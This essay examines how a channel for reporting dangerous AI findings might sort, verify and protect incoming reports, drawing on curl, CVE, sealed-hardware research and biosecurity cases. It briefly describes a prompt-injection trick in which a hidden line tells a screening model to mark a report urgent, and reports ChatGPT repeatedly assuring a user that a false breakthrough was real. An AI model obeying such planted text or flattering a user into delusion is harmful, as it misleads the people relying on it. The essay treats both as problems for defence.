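Software projects have the most recent experience of sorting reports from strangers, and that experience changed completely within a few months of 2026. The best record of it comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in most phones, cars and televisions.

During 2025, people hoping for a bounty sent curl more and more machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, has described several defences Stenberg tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

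By April the junk reports had stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all of them showed signs of AI help, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before the junk began. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but improvements in AI models were probably the main cause of the change. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, and they had not all stopped paying bounties that winter.

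At a base rate of 15%, 76% of the reports that passed the single screen from the opening example would be real. False alarms would then be a minor problem, and the main difficulty would be the work that real reports create. Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day when he wrote *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) in May. He had to confirm each real flaw, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the mistake first appeared and explain it to the public. He was doing little else, and his wife had begun to worry about his health.

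The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July, except those from paying customers, and the maintainers came back rested. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst curl flaws in years. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the release would also fix 21 lesser flaws. If the serious report had arrived in early July, it would have waited a month. That may be a fair risk for a small team, but a channel for dangerous AI findings would need somebody on duty all year.

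Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it handles only the serious ones in private. Stenberg explained in posts accompanying *Scrutinize our assessments* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were plainly below high severity, and that reporters almost never understate a problem. Nearly everyone calls their flaw critical, so that rating does little to help sort reports, but a reporter who calls a flaw minor is usually right. Low ratings would not be as reliable for capability ideas. The AI Dungeon players who discovered step-by-step prompting, for example, had no reason to think it would matter much outside their game.

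GitHub, a code-hosting service, pays more to researchers with a track record of finding flaws. Under rules that took effect on July 27 (GitHub, 2026), an invited researcher earns $30,000 or more for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a minor one, while anyone else earns $10,000 and $250. A researcher can qualify for an invitation with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low. Newcomers get up to four submissions to show that their reports deserve attention.

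The CVE programme, the public catalogue of security flaws, is under pressure too. It recorded 48,171 flaws in 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had recorded 18,247 more, 27.9% above the same period a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Forecasts for all of 2026 ranged from about 50,000 to 70,135. That April, the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity ratings to CVE entries, narrowed the range of entries it analyses.

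The CVE programme held an online forum about AI on July 30, and more than 700 people registered. In the notes published by the CVE Program (2026), some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports, and many said that sorting and checking them had become the main bottleneck. Most complained of more duplicates and false alarms, while a minority saw better evidence and clearer writing. The poll's respondents were volunteers, and the organisers treated it as a trial, so it cannot establish how common each experience is.

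Several participants said that obviously false reports were disappearing because even false ones now looked professional. Readers could once dismiss a false report in seconds because of its bad spelling and muddled reasoning, but now one can fool several readers in a row, as in the example with 100 convincing false alarms.

### Allan Brooks writes to the NSA

A person who sends a false alarm may be entirely sincere. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. That May, Brooks had asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and then that it could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time the chatbot reassured him.

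ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn people, so he wrote to computer security experts and government agencies, including the NSA. The only reply came from a mathematician at an American federal agency, who asked for proof that Brooks didn't have. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and his delusion ended.

Nineteen months after Brooks began, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found real weaknesses in widely used encryption. A summary of his warning would have sounded much like a summary of theirs, so a reader could have told them apart with the mathematician's one-line request but not by subject. For encryption, the recipient can also send an encrypted message and ask the claimant to read it, which tests the claim without anyone describing the method.

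That September a LessWrong user published a guide for people in Brooks's position, *Your LLM-Assisted Scientific Breakthrough Probably Isn't Real*. It advised readers to ask a different model, in a fresh conversation, for frank criticism of the idea, since a chatbot that has encouraged someone for weeks is unreliable for assessing their idea. It also advised them to work out what evidence would prove the idea wrong. In the comments, the author refused to rule out real breakthroughs in advance, citing research in which judges had rated models' ideas at least as highly as people's.

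That caution was wise, because by July 2026 an OpenAI model had supplied the central idea for the two quantum cryptography proofs posted on the same day. A reader who marks a report down because a chatbot was involved, which was reasonable in 2025, will now reject some of the best reports along with the delusional ones.

The guide's test is still worth putting on a channel's front page. It adds no work for the channel, and it might reach somebody like Brooks before he spends another week on the idea. One drawback is that people with a real capability idea would be typing it into a company's product. They could run a free model on their own computer instead, though a model that small will usually be worse at finding flaws.

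### Asking for a demonstration

Demanding proof is the most effective filter in software security. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells newcomers to prepare a working proof of concept, meaning a harmless demonstration of the attack, before they submit a report. Stenberg asks for a script that the maintainers can run. The Anthropic researcher who reported the serious curl flaw supplied a complete working setup, which must have helped the team confirm it so quickly.

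Stenberg also wants every report to open with a short paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. He argues that anyone who can't write this paragraph does not yet understand the flaw. The rule would suit an AI channel well, because an honest sender can write the paragraph in ten minutes and a reader can read it in thirty seconds. It is harder on people who write poor English, so the channel should accept the paragraph in any language and translate it.

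For AI, though, a strict demand for proof shuts out some of the people whose reports matter most. A chemist may recognise that a model's answer is dangerous and rightly refuse to test it in a laboratory. Someone with a training idea may be unable to afford the computing to test it, and requiring them to show that it works encourages them to build the dangerous system. Demanding proof also favours striking findings that take a minute to demonstrate over slower ones, such as a model that behaves differently after weeks of use.

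The people running a channel could ask for the easiest evidence to provide that would change a reader's mind. For a finding, that might be the model's name, the date and a transcript with the dangerous parts removed. For an idea, it might be a result on a very small model, or a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Asking for money

Another way to discourage bad reports is to take a small deposit and return it unless the report is junk. This works on people who send reports in bulk for money. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of earning $250, GitHub's public reward for a minor flaw. The sender expects $2.50 per report, so it pays to send as many as possible. If the sender also forfeits a $5 deposit on every failed report, they lose an average of $2.45 per report.

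But a confidential channel for dangerous ideas would probably pay no bounty, so it would attract few senders of this kind. Most of its false alarms would come from people who believe what they report. Brooks spent 300 hours on his discovery, so having to pay $5 would hardly have deterred him.

Requiring senders to pay a deposit seems to do more harm than good here. It would turn away teenagers, people without a bank card, and people in countries where the payment company does not operate. It would also end anonymity for most senders, since card payments include a name. Some people with a true warning would feel insulted at being charged to do the recipient a favour.

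### Who is asking, and who vouches for them

Reputation is a useful guide when the same people report repeatedly. GitHub can see that a researcher has been right in six of the last eight cases. But most people who report flaws to curl have never written to the project before, and many use pseudonyms. Someone who has only one dangerous idea will never build a record, and a good record of finding holes in websites is weak evidence that a person understands model training.

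GitHub's allowance of four submissions deals with part of this by limiting how much an unknown person can send while still reading some of it. An AI channel could be stricter, reading one report from each new sender and inviting more if the first is reasonable. People will open extra accounts to get around the limit, as they did at curl, but they have less reason to without a reward.

An expert's recommendation can make up for a reporter's lack of a track record. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter to warn President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb and had Albert Einstein sign it. Einstein's name got attention that Szilard's alone might not have. The biosecurity researchers who offered on the Effective Altruism Forum to hear about new threats volunteered for a role much like Einstein's.

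Requiring a referral excludes people who don't know an expert, the very people a public channel is meant to serve. It also shifts the sorting to experts who never agreed to do it. If each of the 10,000 senders wrote to five professors, the professors would receive 50,000 messages and would soon stop opening them. Each expert who did read an idea could also misuse it or accidentally reveal it. Referral therefore works best as an option that lets a trusted person bring a report straight to the second screen, while all other reports still get read.

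### Letting AI read first

An AI screener could read 10,000 reports in an afternoon, in any language, and group the duplicates. At the CVE forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described a screening tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Invented ones are common in bad reports, so this check should remove many of those reports without anyone having to judge their arguments. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia told the forum that models rate severity better when they answer specific questions about a flaw than when they only produce a score.

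Galinkin also warned that models can misjudge reports, fail silently, or be manipulated. For example, a sender might hide an instruction in a report telling the screening model to mark it urgent. Models are also overconfident. A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team accepted only one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that a later scan by another Anthropic tool did better. Of its 45 findings, 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and 3 were not real problems. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

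The most serious weakness of screening reports with an AI model is that the same model may have helped write them, and it will probably miss the same flaws in an argument again. Using a different company's model helps, though models trained on much the same text may share some errors. A coordinator that pastes capability ideas into a developer's commercial product also discloses them to that developer. To avoid this, it would need to run a model on its own machines.

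AI screening is most likely to shut out people with unusual ideas. A model may mark down a report of a new training method because the method contradicts published research, but a real discovery might contradict it too. AI screeners should therefore set the order in which people read reports, and reject only obvious junk such as advertising.

It is hard to measure how many real warnings a screen misses. In the opening example, the first screen rejects 9,496 reports, which contain on average half a real one. An auditor who reread a random 500 of them would have less than a 3% chance of finding a real one. A better method is to plant reports already known to be real or false. Airports test their X-ray operators this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. A channel could disguise 50 old warnings that proved true, mix them with new reports and count how many pass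 the screen. Some should be in bad English from unknown senders, since a screen that passes 45 of the 50 may still reject every report of that kind.

### Decision trees

Whoever sorts the reports, human or machine, needs rules for which to handle first. For software flaws, CERT/CC and CISA use a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a few questions, each with two or three possible answers, and follows a decision tree to a result rather than adding up points. The questions in CISA's version include whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. The result is one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the flaw to acting on it immediately.

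CERT/CC's version for coordinators is closer to what an AI channel needs. The analyst assesses whether the report is already public, whether anyone has contacted the supplier, whether the report is credible, how many suppliers the flaw affects and whether it threatens public safety. The analyst then declines the case, tracks it or coordinates a response. Two analysts who disagree can see which answer they disagree about, and a reviewer can check the reasoning a year later.

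The tree is less help in deciding whether a report is credible. It covers this with a single question, yet judging credibility is nearly all of the difficulty with a stranger's claim about AI. Some of its other questions make no sense for a training idea, which has no supplier to contact.

The first question in a decision tree for AI reports could be whether people might come to harm within days if the report were true. If so, somebody would read it that day, whoever sent it. The next question would be whether a reader could check the central claim within an hour. The hobbyist's router report passes this test because a reader can give the chatbot the same code and see what it finds, so the sender's credentials hardly matter. If a quick check is impossible, the reader would ask the sender for one more piece of evidence and set a date to look again.

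This tree would give too little priority to slow dangers. A cheaper way to train models wouldn't harm anyone within days and couldn't be checked in an hour, so a report of such a capability idea would go to the back of the queue and stay there whenever the channel was busy. The simplest protection is to set aside some of the readers' time, perhaps one day a week, for the oldest reports in that queue.

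## Assessing an idea without spreading it

When a reader finally gets to an old report about a training idea and asks the obvious question of how the method works, the answer reveals the method to them, whether or not it turns out to be dangerous.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for ordinary inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), while examining whether competitive markets would pay for enough research. He saw a paradox in selling information, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth to them until they have learned it, and by then they have it for free. A drinks company won't pay for a secret recipe before reading it and has no need to pay afterward.

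Businesses have partial remedies. The inventor can patent the recipe or sue a company that steals it. Arrow thought the law could protect information only partly, because using it reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job. Buyers can also estimate the information's value from what similar information has been worth on average.

These remedies work badly for a dangerous idea. A patent normally publishes the method. A lawsuit may compensate the inventor, but it can't make the method secret again. Nearly all the ideas that strangers send in are worthless, so a reader who judged each one by the average would reject them all. A sale succeeds when the buyer gets the method, but with a dangerous idea it may be best if the reader learns that the method works without learning what it is.

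### Telling the idea in stages

An outsider can first describe only the effect, then prove it, and hand over the method last. Most claims will fail before the last step, so the reader will never see most of the methods. In the earlier example, three screens cut 10,000 reports to about five. If those screens worked as well without the methods, a thief who broke into the channel would find about five methods instead of 10,000.

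The screens probably would not work as well, because anyone can claim to have halved the cost of training, and a reader can't tell from the claim alone whether it is true. Some descriptions also reveal too much, so the outsider should say how large the saving is but not where it comes from.

### Testing the result

An outsider can keep a method secret by running it themselves and letting the assessor test only what it produces. For example, if someone claims to have a way of getting an old model to solve hard mathematics problems, the assessor can write 50 new problems and ask for the answers within an hour.

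The test problems must be new, or the outsider could have prepared the answers. Even then, the outsider could secretly use a better model to solve them. Claims about how much computing the training took are harder to test, because the finished model shows only how well the training worked. The assessor can pay for the computer and measure its use, but the outsider could still use other machines. Anyone else who ran the method would usually discover such cheating, so it could waste the assessor's money but would be unlikely to fool anyone for long.

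Researchers can support some results with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In March 2026, Google researchers published new estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the encryption behind many cryptocurrencies. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, they withheld the design of the attack and published a zero-knowledge proof to support the estimates. They had good reason to offer proof, since an unsupported claim of this kind could itself cause a panic. SecurityWeek reported that Google coordinated the approach with the US government and that the method could become a model for later disclosures.

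The proof had a flaw, however. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used the flaw to produce a proof for a design that seemed to need half as many operations as Google's. Google fixed the flaw, and its scientific claims still stand. An assessor who relied on such a proof would need an expert to check the program that produced it. The technique suits short calculations better than AI training, because proving every step of a training run would take far more computation than the run itself.

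### Proving priority with a hash

Outsiders may hesitate to describe an idea because they fear losing credit for it. A cryptographic hash, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, can help. The same document always gives the same string, but nobody can practically recover the document from the string or find another document that gives the same string. An outsider who publishes the hash today can publish the document years later, and anyone can check that the two match.

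In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published hashes of their reports on software flaws that they could not yet describe publicly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they promised to release the reports after the disclosure period. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty". A reader therefore cannot use a hash to decide whether an idea deserves attention.

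Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes on November 2. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the flaw's entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after reporting the flaw, and names the affected project once the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the ledger. This rule is useful because somebody could otherwise publish hashes of 100 predictions and later mention only the one that came true. The dates are less convincing, since they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance. An outsider should send the hash to someone else who will record when it arrived.

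A short document is also easy to guess from its hash. A rival who suspected that the idea concerned the order of training texts could hash thousands of likely descriptions and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

A hash proves that someone had a document by a certain date, but not that a developer later copied it. Developers could regularly publish hashes of their own research notes. If an outsider then sent in a method that a developer already had, the developer could prove that it had the method before the submission.

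### Using fewer reviewers

Eventually somebody may have to read the method. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a probability *p* of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, that is about 10% with five reviewers and 33% with twenty. But a small group is more likely to miss something if, for example, each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing an idea that works and one reviewer's alarm is enough to keep the case open.

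| Reviewers | Chance of a leak | Chance that all of them dismiss a real idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 33% | Almost zero |

If a leak and a miss are equally bad, three reviewers are best. The third reviewer reduces the chance of a miss by 3.2 percentage points and adds 1.9 points to the chance of a leak. A fourth would add another 1.9 points but reduce the chance of a miss by only 0.6.

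Nobody has measured the 2%, and leaks are not really independent. If all the reviewers use the same inbox, one break-in exposes the idea, however few reviewers there are. The coordinator can reduce this risk by giving one reviewer the test results, another the code and only one person everything. Some biologists favour a similar system of tiered access to sensitive data.

A reviewer may also change jobs. Porby, who proposed the private hub for alignment research, thought a rival could far more easily hire a senior person for a lot of money than organise a theft. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* also warned that AI companies might regard anyone who had read the hub's secrets as legally "tainted". That would make the work unattractive to the people best able to do it, since many of them work for AI companies or may want to later.

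### An AI reviewer that forgets

Unlike a human reviewer, a computer can delete a method from its memory on request. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents discuss an invention inside a trusted execution environment, which this section calls sealed hardware. This is a protected part of a computer whose contents should stay secret even from the computer's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, so users can check the program before sending it anything.

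The model starts with an inventor whose idea is worth ω to an investor. Without the investor, the inventor could earn α₀ω from it, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. If the idea has no protection, the investor can use whatever the inventor reveals and pay nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, and the investor earns nothing.

The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent to a sealed computer. The inventor's agent shows the whole idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the computer releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the computer deletes everything.

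Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully serve their owners, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at a price of θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2. This price splits the gain from the deal equally. If an idea is worth $1 million and the inventor could make $400,000 alone, the gain is $600,000, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor keeps $300,000.

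The agents can make moderate mistakes about the price without ruining the arrangement, because the investor's agent has a spending limit and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer. But they must be able to judge the invention. Stephenson and colleagues prefer showing them the whole invention to proving one property at a time, because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. A buyer told only that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Similarly, if an assessor learns only that a method halves the cost of training, they could miss that it also makes models harder to control.

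Stephenson and colleagues do not expect the hardware to be perfect. They suggest splitting the secret among several companies, so that thieves would need *k* of them to recover it. If a group of *k* companies would be caught with probability *q*, and each would then lose *C*, stealing a secret worth ω does not pay as long as

(1 − *q*)ω/*k* ≤ *qC*.

For five companies, any three of which could recover the secret, the paper puts *q* at 4.4% and *C* at $7.5 billion, so secrets worth up to about $1 billion would be safe. This limit is very sensitive to the paper's assumptions, which it describes as "somewhat ad hoc". One assumption is that a conspiracy among three companies is much easier to detect than three separate thefts. Without it, *q* falls to 1.5% and the limit to about $340 million.

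A cheaper training method could save $500 million on a single large run, which is more than the lower limit. Fear of losing customers would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

The arrangement would also have to end differently for a dangerous idea, because a successful deal gives the method to the investor. A coordinator could instead have the computer release only a verdict, such as "serious", "not serious" or "needs a larger test", then delete the rest. The AI would have to run experiments inside the sealed hardware, since nobody can tell whether a training method works just by reading it. Mistakes would also matter more, because a spending limit caps the loss from a bad price, but nothing similar limits the harm if the AI wrongly dismisses a dangerous idea.

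Later experiments found that an unsupported claim about security can lead AI models to reveal more of a secret. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention, and scored how much they revealed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the instructions stated that the hardware was not sealed, and 0.45 when they stated, without evidence, that it was. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less after it. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. The checks were simulated. A thief could also claim that the hardware is sealed, so the inventor should not rely on the model to protect the idea and should check the attestation personally before loading it.

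### Attacks on sealed hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken sealed hardware, sometimes including its attestation. In 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to extract data from Intel's and AMD's latest protected systems. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which an assessor would probably need for a training test. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type.

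*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that an attacker can install in minutes. It interferes with protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, it can make a malicious program's attestation look like a trusted program's. An outsider who checked the attestation would wrongly believe that the idea was going to a program that would delete it.

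Two more attacks on AMD's servers followed in November, and neither needed a special device in the memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both let whoever controls a server read protected data, and Mior can also forge an attestation. In tests on one recent AMD chip, Mior opened protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. AMD has produced fixes, but customers must get part of them from their server makers, and AMD did not plan to give those companies the last Mior update until December.

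An outsider can also verify a genuine machine and still send the idea to the wrong one. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from redirecting the data to another computer.

These were research demonstrations, and the attacks on the hardware itself need physical access or control of the server. Sealed hardware still offers good protection against ordinary hackers and curious colleagues, but it is much weaker against the machine's owner, whom an outsider may distrust. The outsider must therefore still trust a developer that promises to assess an idea in its own sealed hardware. A coordinator could rent the hardware from another company, but several of the largest companies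 that rent out servers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI.

### A claim from start to finish

Suppose an outsider has discovered the new way of ordering training texts described in the first section, which seems to halve the computing needed for training. They take it to an independent coordinator, which releases the details a little at a time.

| Stage | What the outsider reveals | Who sees it |
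|---|---|---|
| Hash | A string of characters | One reader |
| Claim | The size of the saving and of the models tried | The same reader |
| Small test | Finished models with 1 billion parameters | The reader and one tester |
| Larger test | A finished model ten times the size | The reader and the tester |
| Method | The code and an explanation | Three reviewers |

The outsider writes down the method, adds a random number and emails a hash of the two to the reader, who confirms the date but cannot test anything yet. In the next message, the outsider writes that a change to training reaches the same score with half the computing, that six runs on models of up to 100 million parameters showed this, and that nobody else knows. The outsider does not reveal that the change involves the order of the training texts.

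The reader asks for the settings and scores of the ordinary training runs that the outsider used for comparison, then tries to improve on them, which requires no knowledge of the secret. This can catch the common mistake of comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one. If the ordinary method does twice as well after an afternoon's tuning, the reader closes the case.

If the claim passes the earlier checks, the coordinator pays for a blind test. The tester assembles a new collection of texts, withholds some, and trains an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters on the rest. This takes roughly 100 hours on one powerful AI chip. The outsider trains a model on the same training texts, using a rented machine with a meter that the tester can read, and saves copies of the model during training. The tester then measures how well each copy predicts the withheld texts, which the outsider has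 never seen.

Suppose the outsider's model matches the ordinary one after 50 hours. At $3 an hour, the two runs cost $450, and doing the whole test five times costs $2,250. If all five give similar results, luck is an unlikely explanation. The tester can learn little from the finished models about the order of the training texts. But because the models have an ordinary internal structure, the tester can infer that the secret lies in the texts or the training procedure.

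The larger test uses a model with ten times as many parameters, which needs about ten times as much text and therefore 100 times the computing. The ordinary run takes 10,000 chip-hours. If the outsider's model matches it after 5,900, the two runs together cost about $48,000, and the method's advantage has shrunk from 2 times to 1.7 times. If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate with each tenfold increase in size, it would be about 1.2 times for a model with a trillion parameters. That would still save nearly $190 million on a $1 billion training run. Two measurements are a weak basis for this forecast, but they justify taking the idea seriously.

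Three reviewers now read the code for the first time, on a computer with no internet connection. One of them trains a small model from scratch to check whether the outsider secretly used extra machines or a better model's answers. All three search a stored copy of the research literature for earlier versions of the method, and each writes a verdict before seeing the others'. If they agree that the method works and is new, the coordinator can warn a few people who plan for more powerful AI that training may soon become cheaper, without telling them how.

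If the claim had failed the blind test, the coordinator would have lost at most a few thousand dollars and would never have learned the method. The process also has to be quick. If it takes three months and the chance of someone else finding the same idea accrues at a rate of 0.1 per month, there is a 26% chance that somebody will find it before the reviewers finish.

### What no method hides

Even a careful warning reveals some information. A research team that hears someone has halved the cost of training learns that this can be done and that looking for a way to do it is worth the money. Stephenson and colleagues compare this with the Manhattan Project, during which news of a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival countries avoid dead ends.

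Secrecy may gain little time after such an announcement, as happened with Google's secret design. In June, PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that other people had reproduced and improved the design within two months. They might have succeeded anyway, but they knew from Google's figures what they had to match. A coordinator can reveal less by telling planners to prepare for a range of possible savings, without mentioning that anyone has confirmed one.

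Cost is a harder problem. On the same assumptions, an ordinary training run for a model with 100 billion parameters would cost $3 million, and one with a trillion would cost $300 million. The organisations that can pay for such a test are mostly AI developers and governments, and both have reasons to use the method themselves. Asking them to fund the test also reveals that the idea has passed at least some cheaper tests.

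Without that money, the coordinator has to rely on small models, which can make a method look better or worse than it would in larger ones. Muon's advantage shrank as models grew. Step-by-step prompting seemed to work only in models far larger than those in the example, so it would have failed both tests. A coordinator that cannot afford a larger test should therefore keep a promising method secret even if the evidence is incomplete, and should record a failure as "did not work at this size" so that someone can try again when computing is cheaper.

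## How biosecurity has handled dangerous findings

Biologists have been deciding for much longer than AI researchers whether to publish results that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Three times since 2011, scientists have withheld such a finding while they and others decided what to do with it.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, so other scientists learned that such a virus could be made before any official had considered whether to let them know.

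*Science* and *Nature* planned to publish the papers. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed them. In December it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had no power to enforce this. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed, and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The Hindu's *‘Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers’* (2012) reported that board members first explained their reasons on the record on February 2.

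Later that month the World Health Organization held a meeting where the authors clarified their results and participants discussed unpublished data. The authors then revised both papers, and the board met again in private on March 29 and 30. Members questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

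NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority now thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, so the papers would be of little immediate use to an attacker. New evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in animals. Members also feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States withheld the information.

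The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus was probably as lethal as the original and that his paper would help an attacker right away. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because the existing surveillance system could not spot such a virus before it spread. In a letter that leaked to the press, one of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The US health secretary accepted the majority's advice in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

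The reversal looked bad, but the board had learned more between its two decisions. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said his group had been able to explain how close viruses already circulating in birds were to gaining this ability. A longer conversation with the researchers in the autumn might have avoided much of the trouble.

Leaving out the methods makes sense only if vaccine makers and health officials can still get them, and nobody had a lawful, secure way to decide who should. Both the board's majority and its minority called for one, but no leading journal tried it until 13 years later.

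### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the natural predators of bacteria might not eat it.

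Chemists pointed out the danger of mirror bacteria in the 1990s, but few people paid attention because the prospect of making them was so remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026) points out in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that no immunologist attended. The same year, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria.

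Esvelt grew worried, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, at a restaurant, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, so he consulted leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he knew well, and they found none either. The group that formed through these conversations came to include Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to work towards mirror cells. From late 2023 its members worked more formally, asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's survival.

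In the second half of 2024 the group wrote up its argument and briefed the White House, the NSA, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. It published a warning in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. The press does not seem to have found out in the roughly 34 months between Esvelt's conversation with Relman and the warning's publication. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that the warning had come at least a decade before anyone could build the organism.

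The scientists who warned about mirror life had a good reason to go public. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they thought that if nobody raised serious concerns, well-meaning researchers would probably create it in the ordinary course of their work. A public warning gave those researchers a chance to avoid the danger. Staying silent would also have kept little secret, because much of the underlying science was already published. The geneticist George Church thought that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published work.

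The warning has had some effect. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. But some scientists remain unconvinced. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror organisms were "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that broad restrictions could block useful medical research.

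These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. The long private consultation strengthened the argument, but it also kept scientists outside the group from examining the case until its members had made up their minds.

### The flaw in DNA screening

Scientists who need a gene usually order the DNA from a company, which uses software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing an example for a workshop when they found that AI-redesigned versions of the poison ricin could get past this software. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

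Horvitz and Wittmann were outsiders to the companies that sold DNA, but they were unusually well connected. Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and he went directly to the heads of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), a biosecurity official from the National Security Council came to the workshop and told him he probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

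The team then borrowed the methods of coordinated disclosure from software security. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided they could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. That was sensible, because such people would learn little they could not have found out themselves, and some of them could help.

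| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Microsoft team found the flaw | Two DNA companies and a few officials |
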